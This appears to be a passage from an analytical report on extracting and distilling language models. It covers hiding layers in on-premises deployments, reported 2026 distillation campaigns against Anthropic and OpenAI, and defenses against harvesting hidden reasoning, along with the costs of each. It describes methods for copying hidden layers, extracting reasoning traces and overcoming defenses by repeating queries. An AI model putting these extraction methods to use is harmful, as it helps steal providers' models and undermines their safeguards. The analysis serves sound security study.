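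Wolfram and Schein compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B with the version Google had trained to follow instructions. On ordinary web text, the two matched closely at every depth. On prompts that tested instruction-following, they matched closely in the early layers but much less in the later ones. For a product like Sonar, the public early layers may therefore be a good approximation even if the developer didn't freeze them. But comparing nearest neighbours is a coarse test, and it may miss changes large enough to spoil the equation-solving attack.

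For a closed model without a public ancestor, the extractor can rely only on the resemblance between separately trained models. None of these studies measures how many queries or how much computation that resemblance saves. The closest evidence is Fu and colleagues' experiment with image services. Students built on a different public encoder from the target's copied the target better than students without one on two image datasets, but worse on a third, of house numbers. Even the improvements may have nothing to do with similarity to the target, because an encoder trained on many pictures helps with recognising objects anyway.

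To separate the effect of a base's resemblance to the target from that of its capability, researchers would need several equally capable public bases that resemble the target to different degrees. They could then train a student from each on the same answers and see whether students from the closer bases needed fewer answers to copy the target. The BERT experiments, in which the stronger XLNet made a better copy than BERT itself did, suggest that the effect of resemblance may be small. Any saving from resemblance is already included in the saving from starting with a public base.

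## What happens when the early layers are the secret part

An extractor may also have all of a model except its early layers. This can happen when a provider installs a closed model on a customer's own computers but keeps a few layers secret. Hospitals and government agencies often need to run models on their own computers because they can't send their records to an outside API. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026), which is about running open models on-premises, cites an estimate that on-premises hardware accounted for 15.9% of the world's spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025.

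Someone who controls a computer can read a model's weights from its memory. To prevent this, a provider can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the hardware that the computer's owner cannot read. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that sealing off a whole network can make it up to 50 times slower. Researchers have therefore proposed sealing only some of the layers and running the rest on ordinary graphics chips. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes newer protected systems that include graphics chips and should be more efficient. If running a whole model in these systems becomes cheap enough, providers will have less reason to split one.

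### Hiding the first two layers or the last two

In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues tested which layers a provider should hide. Their largest model was the chat version of Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers. They hid the first two layers in one version and the last two in another. The extractor knew the design of the hidden layers and the exact weights of the other 78, and could see the model's answers and the vectors that left the hidden part.

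The researchers made a copy by filling the gap with layers of random weights and training the whole model on the original's answers to 51,000 prompts. Half the prompts were exam questions from MMLU's training material, and half were general instructions from Alpaca. The table shows some of the scores, including those of a copy that started with all 80 layers random. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

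| Test | Guessing | Original | First two hidden | Last two hidden | All hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 80.7% | 50.5% | 79.1% | 50.8% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 74.7% | 51.2% | 72.9% | 51.1% |
| MMLU | 25% | 63.1% | 23.2% | 63.6% | 23.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0% | 73.5% | 0.0% | 52.7% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 53.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Average share of original's score, all tests | | | 21.7% | 74.9% | 22.6% |

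The 21.7% comes almost entirely from guessing, since a copy that guesses on PIQA gets over 60% of the original's score on that test. The extractor was missing only two early layers, but it didn't benefit from having the other 78. When the two missing layers were late ones, the copy matched the original on some tests and recovered about half of its mathematics score.

The copy without the first two layers and the copy without any layers both scored at chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that hiding two early layers protects a model about as well as hiding all of it. That holds for the attack they ran, but two layers may still be easier to recover than 80, because the test can't show which copy was closer to working when both score at chance.

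Hiding early layers only slightly reduced how well customers could fine-tune the model. After fine-tuning for mathematics, it scored 62.4% with the first two layers hidden, 62.5% with the last two hidden and 64.1% with nothing hidden.

### The transition layer

The researchers also hid one layer at a time in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers.

| Hidden layer | Copy's average score, as a share of the original's |
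|---|---|
| 1st | 31% |
| 17th | 37% |
| 21st | 51% |
| 25th | 69% |
| 31st | 86% |
| All | 31% |

The floor is 31% here because these figures divide one average score by another, whereas the earlier ones average the ratios from individual tests. Recovery stayed near the floor for hidden layers up to about the fourteenth, then rose steadily. Huang and colleagues use the term "transition layer" for the point where the rise starts.

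The position of the transition varies widely between models. In Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers, it came at about the 24th layer. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights, the researchers hid layers in pairs. The copy recovered 29% with the first pair hidden but 56% with the second pair hidden, so only the first two layers were hard to replace. The small model OPT-350M had no transition. Its copies recovered 81% to 91% whichever layers were hidden, though even a copy with every layer random reached 61%, because the original was not far above chance on many of the tests.

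Hiding only part of a layer protected the model much less than hiding all of it. A copy of Llama2-7B recovered 56% of the original's performance when only the first layer's four attention matrices were hidden, but 29% when the whole layer (about 200 million weights) was hidden.

### Why early errors are harder to repair

Huang and colleagues explain the transition with a theorem about a simplified, infinitely deep transformer that has attention but no feed-forward blocks. In each layer, attention averages the tokens' vectors, and the result is added to each token's existing vector. The part that all the vectors share therefore doubles, while the differences between them grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1.

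Take β = 0.5 and a text of two tokens with the values 1 and −1, which have nothing in common. Suppose that a slightly wrong layer adds 0.01 to both. Five layers later, the common part is 0.01 × 2⁵ = 0.32 and the differences have grown to 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, so the error is still small. Forty layers later, the common part is about 1,000 times as large as the differences, and the two tokens are almost indistinguishable. An error near the end of the model has too few layers left to grow in. The theorem places the transition at a fraction

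α* = log₂(2/(1 + β))

of the way through the model. For β = 0.5 this is 0.415, or about the first 13 layers of 32.

The theorem is a weak explanation of the experiments. The same growth rates apply to the original model, so its tokens would also become indistinguishable unless their common part was exactly zero. Real models also have feed-forward blocks, which can change the vectors in ways that the theorem's model can't.

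A simpler reason may be enough to explain why early layers are harder to replace than late ones. Each layer is trained on the vectors that the layers before it produce. A wrong first layer therefore gives every later layer vectors unlike any it was trained on, whereas a wrong late layer leaves nearly all the others working correctly, and its replacement only has to learn the last steps towards the logits.

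Huang and colleagues replaced one layer of Llama2-7B with random weights and measured the model's loss before any further training. The loss was 3.1 when they replaced the 31st layer and 11.1 when they replaced the first. A model that gave each of Llama's 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.4, so the model with a random first layer started out worse than a uniform guess.

Their deployment method, SOLID, uses this measurement to set how many early layers to hide. It replaces more and more early layers with random ones until the loss is within 5% of a fully random model's. For Llama2-7B, one layer was enough. The starting loss predicted the results of their attacks well, but the argument for using it assumes that training changes the weights only slightly. That assumption is reasonable for an extractor with a small set of answers to train on, but much less so for one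 willing to train for longer.

### A cheap attack

The extractors in these experiments didn't train for long. They went through 51,000 passages three times, and each passage had at most 512 tokens, so they trained on at most 78 million tokens. By the 6ND rule, training a 70-billion-weight copy on that many tokens takes about 3.3×10¹⁹ FLOP, or 23 chip-hours at the speed Meta reached with Llama 3.1. At $2 per hour, that is $46.

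The researchers also tried up to 500,000 passages on Llama2-7B with its first layer hidden. The copy still recovered only about 25%, and its MMLU score went from 24.3% to 26.4%, where guessing gives 25%. Ten times the data made almost no difference, which is some evidence that a moderately larger budget would also fail. But even this run would have cost under $100 in computation at the same rates, so the experiments show that a very cheap attack fails but don't establish what a successful one would cost.

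The extractor probably had enough information to do better. In another version of the attack, the researchers trained the replacement layers to reproduce the vectors leaving the hidden part, but the copy of Llama2-70B still recovered only 22.4%. The same attack on Llama2-7B recovered 25%. Each of that model's vectors has 4,096 numbers, so even if the passages averaged only 50 tokens, the extractor would have had about 10 billion numbers from which to work out 200 million weights. The data may well have been enough to determine the right weights, but the training seems not to have found them, and a better method might.

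### One attention head on a server

Ordinary training was enough when much less of the model was missing. *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs* (Folkerts and Tsoutsos, 2024) studied a version of GPT-2 Small that a customer runs locally except for one attention head, which stays on the provider's server. The customer encrypts the head's input, and the server computes the output without being able to read either. The encryption protects the customer's text, and withholding the head is supposed to protect the model.

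Keeping the head secret offered little protection. The researchers sent the server random inputs and trained a replacement head on the results. After 1,000 queries, the replacement matched the real head almost as closely as after 50,000, with an average squared error of 0.0020 compared with 0.0018. They attribute the remaining error mostly to the rounding that encryption requires.

The three hidden tables contain 768 × 64 weights each, about 147,000 in total. Each query returned 8 × 64 = 512 numbers, so 1,000 queries returned more than three times as many numbers as there were weights. The extractor could also choose any input vector and read the head's output directly. Folkerts and Tsoutsos write that the replacement's weights converge to the originals, though matching outputs can't rule out differences in the weights whose effects cancel out. They recommend that providers keep a larger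 and more complex part of the model on the server.

A full decoder layer of Llama2-7B has over 1,000 times as many weights as this head and combines many heads with a feed-forward block. The two results are therefore compatible, but neither covers the wide range of gap sizes between them.

### When a public model can fill the gap

Huang and colleagues always started their replacements for the hidden layers from random weights. Their experiments are meant to represent a provider that trained its own model and published nothing. A real extractor copying Llama2-70B's chat version would have used the first two layers of its base model, which Meta has published.

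Zhang and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the owner had adapted a public model. They reviewed designs from 2018 to 2023 that split a network between protected and open hardware, and attacked one of each of five types. One protected the first four layers, and another protected only the last. The targets were classifiers of the kind that run on phones, and they returned only a label. The extractor could get labels for less than 1% as many examples as the owner had trained on, but could also use the exposed weights and the public model.

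The extractor made poor copies when the whole network was protected. Protecting only part of the network, as existing designs do, made the copies 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate, and exposing all of it made them 4.24 times as accurate. Partial protection therefore prevented only 10% to 15% of the accuracy gain from full exposure.

Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to the order of the owner's steps. The owner fine-tunes a public model on private data before splitting it, so the private information may already have spread through all the layers. An attacker can get some of it from the exposed layers and approximate the rest well from the public model. The researchers' alternative, TEESlice, reverses the order. The owner leaves the public model unchanged and unprotected, trains small private additions to it, and protects all of the additions. This made extraction about as hard as protecting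 the whole network did, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier designs.

The contrast with Llama2 suggests that a hidden early layer seriously hinders copying mainly when nobody has published a closely related one. However, the experiments also differ in other ways. For example, small classifiers are easier to copy than language models.

### Similar work, private weights

Separately trained models process text in similar ways at similar depths, but 78 exact layers of Llama2-70B were useless without the other two. Another model's early layers may process text in the same way, but their output is in a different form from the one the later layers learned to use.

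An extractor with the model on its own computer might be able to use a linear map to convert a public model's vectors into that model's, as Chen and colleagues did when they joined models. The extractor in Huang's experiments could see the vectors needed to fit such a map, so a public model's early layers and a fitted map might have been a better starting point than random weights. None of the three attacks tried this, so replacing private early layers may cost less than the results suggest.

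A customer who can use a model only through an API doesn't have its later layers or any of its hidden vectors, so we can learn little from these experiments about how hard that model is to copy. The API already hides every layer, so the provider gains nothing by giving the early ones special protection.

One comparison by Huang and colleagues comes close to the case of a closed model with public early layers. They tested a design that leaves the first six layers open, hides the rest and adds noise to the answers. An extractor who had the exact first six layers of Llama2-70B recovered 21.6% of its performance, compared with 22.6% for an extractor who had none. Both copies were again at chance, so the comparison can't measure any saving that would appear with more training. But six exact early layers were not enough to make a useful copy from 51,000 answers when the other 74 layers started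 from random weights.

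## Reported extraction campaigns and the price of restricted outputs

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese rivals of collecting their models' answers to train competing models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges, far more than any published experiment has used. We can estimate from this count what the answers cost, but not how much they helped. Both companies have since made their models' hidden reasoning harder to obtain, which should raise the price of a copy.

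### What the companies reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of carrying out such attacks through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said this breached its terms of service and its ban on commercial use from China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, handling politically sensitive questions |
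| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, using tools |

In some of DeepSeek's exchanges, Claude graded answers against a list of criteria rather than producing example answers for a student model to imitate. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

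In February, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt in July to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and a related group of more than 15,000 users, whose activity OpenAI had stopped by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but did not know whether everyone involved belonged to the same operation.

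The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made broader accusations in an advisory of 8 September. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies on Anthropic's list, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. They said the campaigns dated back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew about them. They also said distillation itself is a legitimate technique.

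### Denials and unverified claims

Moonshot denied in July that it had made its model Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not settle the question in its later post, which omitted how many of the users had links to Moonshot, which models they targeted and how often they succeeded.

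Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026) raises the possibility that the July campaign helped train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the campaign peaked, so answers collected at the peak could have helped train only a later model or a later version of K3.

DeepSeek faced similar accusations in early 2025, and says that it did not deliberately add OpenAI's answers to its pre-training data. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the accusations as rebutted and later renewed, and notes that nobody outside the accused companies knows how they train their models.

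Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies saw on their own services. It says it has high confidence in them, but outsiders can't inspect the records. The agencies' advisory may not be fully independent confirmation, because Anthropic and OpenAI both share their findings with government bodies. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. A count of exchanges isn't enough to support its claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Testing that claim would require comparing a rival's model with one trained in the same way but without Claude's answers.

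Critics also object that the accusers trained their models on other people's work. Few of the people who wrote the web pages used for pre-training agreed to it. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This weakens the companies' moral complaint, but it isn't evidence about whether the campaigns took place.

The legal position is also unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had alleged breaches of corporate law, but Anthropic's post mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had lobbied rather than sued because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. OpenAI has responded by making its contract terms more explicit. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus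 reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), its rules from 20 November forbid using its models to produce training examples, practice tasks, grades or rankings for a competing model, including on someone else's behalf.

### The query bill for 16 million exchanges

Anthropic's post gives no token counts, so any estimate of the bill has to assume a length for each exchange. A short exchange might have a 1,000-token question and a 1,000-token answer. A long one, such as a coding task, might have 10,000 tokens of files and instructions and a 5,000-token response from Claude. That response would be about as long as the average example DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1.

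SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly targeted. Sonnet 4.5's list price was $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and Opus 4.1 cost five times as much. At Sonnet 4.5's prices, a short exchange cost 1.8 cents and a long one 10.5 cents.

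| Assumed length | Tokens in 16 million exchanges | Bill at Sonnet 4.5 prices | Bill at Opus 4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 read, 1,000 written | 32 billion | $288,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10,000 read, 5,000 written | 240 billion | $1.7 million | $8.4 million |

The agencies describe billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, which suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange and so fits the assumption of short exchanges better. But they were describing six companies and four American developers, and coding work often involves much longer texts. The companies may also not have paid the list price. Anthropic says they bought access through resellers, whose fees would raise the bill, while bulk discounts would lower it.

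The bill is between 0.07% and 2.1% of the cost of a $400 million training run, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run up to July 2026.

### Why the bill is not the price of a copy

Training a student on the answers would add little to the cost. At the earlier rate of $3.40 per million tokens, one pass through the answers with a student of 405 billion weights would cost $54,000 for the short exchanges and $272,000 for the long ones. The model that the student starts from and the training that follows cost much more.

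MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost $234,000 to $1.4 million at Sonnet's prices. According to its accounts, the company spent $141 million on R&D computing, 100 to 600 times as much, although that sum also paid for other work and may cover an earlier period than some of the exchanges. Even so, a company accused of copying on a very large scale was still paying for a great deal of its own computation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, says that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many answers its maker collects and partly on how much computation the maker has for training.

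The exchanges also covered only some of Claude's abilities. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. MiniMax mostly sought coding and tool use. The $400 million training run also produces general knowledge and language ability, and a few billion tokens of answers transfer broad knowledge poorly.

Answers can be valuable even when the bill is small. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost between $2,700 and $16,000 at Sonnet's prices. That is less than a fifth of the number of examples, 800,000, that it used to train the models distilled from R1. If DeepSeek used Claude's grades to choose which of its own model's answers to reinforce, each exchange could have affected much more training than a single example would. But if DeepSeek had other ways of grading, the exchanges may have saved it very little.

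### Why hidden reasoning is good training data

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. OpenAI and Anthropic don't show customers the full trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, posted on 20 November, says traces can contain information missing from the final answer. In a post quoted by The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic calls traces the most valuable data for distillation.

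Suppose someone asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. A student that sees only the answer, 47, can memorise it and learn nothing that helps with the next question. The reasoning trace might add the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 to get 53, then subtract the 6 multiples of 15 because they were counted twice. A student that has learned those steps can find the answer for the numbers up to 200, which is 66 + 40 − 13 = 93.

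A well-written final answer might also show this calculation, but like the human-written solutions that DeepSeek criticised, it would probably leave out the first attempt and the discovery of the mistake. For harder problems, the trace may also include several failed approaches and the reasons for abandoning them.

Hiding the reasoning trace raises the price of the visible output, because providers generally charge the same rate for hidden reasoning. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer at $15 per million tokens. The customer pays 8.25 cents. If only the answer is useful for training, that is $165 per million useful tokens, 11 times the list price. The actual increase is smaller because both companies return a summary of the reasoning, which the student model can also learn from.

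### Exact traces against summaries

OpenAI tested how much more a student learns from exact traces than from summaries. It trained two copies of the same pre-trained model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. The training data for one copy contained only what an ordinary user would see (the final answers, the summaries and the teacher's tool use). The data for the other copy also included the exact traces.

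After this first round of training, the student with the exact traces usually scored higher on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then gave both students further reinforcement learning. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact traces now led only when the two could use the largest amount of computation tested. With less, the student trained on summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* accurately reports that the advantage of exact traces persisted at higher computing budgets, but omits that summaries did better at lower ones.

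One possible explanation is that the student trained on the exact traces learned to reason at greater length, which helps only if it has enough computation to finish. OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces may limit how much cyberattack ability a student gains. That conclusion is reasonable for a student with a large computing budget, but with a smaller budget, summaries appear to be at least as good, and an extractor can buy those without getting past any protection. The study was internal and covered only one skill area.

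Javaheri and colleagues likewise found that later training can restore some of what defenses remove.

### How much the new safeguards raise the price

On 12 October, Anthropic said that its new safeguards had reduced the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%. According to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, this means that extractors were getting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning. The figure therefore doesn't cover ordinary answers or measure how much worse the resulting student models are. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that Anthropic measured the drop on its own platform without an independent audit, and that extractors may have turned to other providers.

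We also can't convert the drop directly into a price. If extractors made as many attempts as before, each token of reasoning now costs them 10 to 100 times as much. But Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, so some of the drop may reflect fewer attempts, in which case the price per token has risen by less.

OpenAI published success rates per attempt, which are easier to convert into costs. It had automated attackers try to obtain reasoning from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and from GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. If a fraction s of attempts succeed, an extractor needs 1/s attempts on average for each trace. The table assumes that each attempt costs 10.5 cents, the cost of the long exchange above, and that the extractor wants 800,000 traces, the number of examples used to train R1's students.

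| Reasoning sought | Success rate before | Success rate after | Cost of 800,000 traces before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | $156,000 | $42 million |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | $367,000 | $9.3 million |

The lowest cost in the table rises 60-fold, from $156,000 to $9.3 million. That is less than the estimated $53 million for the chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, but far more than the $294,000 that DeepSeek says it spent on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1. A company with a good base model would therefore probably do better to train that model to reason than to copy another model's reasoning.

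The real increase could be much smaller. OpenAI's rates are averages over several attacking models, while an extractor would use only whatever worked best. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and people may find methods that its automated attackers did not.

Anthropic's safeguards also affect ordinary customers. The company says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000, but extraction attempts may be much rarer than legitimate requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attempt and the filter caught every one, it could still block up to ten legitimate requests for each attempt. Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September to make repeated attempts expensive, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Some developers have also had to change their software to fit the new restrictions. Anthropic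 says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold.

### Stating what an extractor can do

A success rate or a reduction in harvested data applies only to extractors like those tested. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone who tests a defense should state three things about the extractor: its query budget (how many calls it can make to the model), its data budget (how many different questions it has) and its interface profile (what it can send, what the provider does to the model's output and what comes back).

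Most earlier tests asked each question exactly once, so they did not separate the budget for distinct questions from the budget for API calls. An extractor with 5,000 good questions and money for 20,000 calls could ask each question four times and keep the best answers. This may be easier than finding new questions, since repeating an old one costs only the API fee.

The restrictions affect different parts of this description. Account bans, usage limits and higher prices reduce the query budget. Summarising the reasoning changes the interface profile. So did removing detailed log-probabilities, which ended the cheap attack on the final layer. A provider has little influence over the data budget. Anthropic reported in September, according to Tom's Hardware, that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude within ten days. If Moonshot kept the answers for training, its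 customers were supplying realistic questions for free.

Libon and colleagues applied the framework to antidistillation sampling, a defense that changes the teacher's word choices so that students learn less from its outputs. Its designers had tested it with one call per question. At a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 20%, it lowered the student's by about 40%. Libon's team found that the student recovered almost all of its accuracy at the three mildest settings they tried when there were at least twice as many calls as questions.

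Doubling the calls doubles the bill, from $288,000 to $576,000 for the short exchanges above. A defense that an extractor can overcome at that price offers little protection against a company that spends over $100 million on computing. The defense also raises costs similarly for honest customers. If it lowers the share of correct answers to 70%, and each attempt has the same chance of success, a customer needs an average of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 calls per correct answer. Libon and colleagues therefore suggest that tests should give the extractor at least as many calls per question as an ordinary customer would need.

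They count only calls and questions as costs and leave out the extractor's own computation, because a provider can't control it. That makes sense for testing a defense, but it omits most of what MiniMax and similar companies spend.

### Nine restrictions compared

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured nine ways of altering or cutting a teacher's answers. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older public model from the same developer. For each restriction, the student trained on altered answers to the same 10,000 questions: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general ones. The table shows the strongest version of each kind of restriction. The conversation score runs from 1 to 10, and the last column gives the mathematics score that the teacher's own customers would get.

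| What the teacher returns | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heavily reworded answers | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| Deliberately wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Final answers without reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

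Only removing the reasoning made a large difference, and only in mathematics. Jiang notes that the student was worse at mathematics after training than before, probably because it had learned to skip the intermediate steps. An extractor who tested this student would discard it and go back to the untrained version.

The teacher's score in the last column fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which casts doubt on this result, because deleting the reasoning from a finished response shouldn't change the final answer. Either the deletion often removed or garbled the answer, or the teacher had to answer without working the problem out. If the same thing happened to the training answers, the student was learning from mostly wrong or missing answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those answers from the effect of losing the reasoning. Commercial reasoning models still work through the problem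 before returning an intact answer, so hiding their reasoning should reduce the accuracy customers get by much less than Jiang's figures suggest.

The other restrictions may also look weaker than they are. Jiang deliberately chose a student that was already capable, and it could have kept high scores while learning little from the teacher. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, report that rewriting the teacher's reasoning can weaken students considerably without making the teacher's answers worse. Both results can be right, because Jiang's rewording was meant to preserve the content of each answer, whereas Ma's team rewrote the reasoning to make it less useful for training. Jiang also asked each question only once and did not check the answers. An extractor who checked them could throw out many of the wrong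 ones.

No restriction made the student noticeably worse at programming. It solved four more of the 164 problems without the reasoning than with full answers, but that difference may be chance. Jiang suggests that code is hard to protect because a working program contains the method for solving the problem. The test used short, self-contained functions, which are much simpler than the long coding tasks that companies want models for. If the result also holds for those tasks, hiding the reasoning would give the least protection to coding, the skill that MiniMax mainly sought in its 13 million exchanges.
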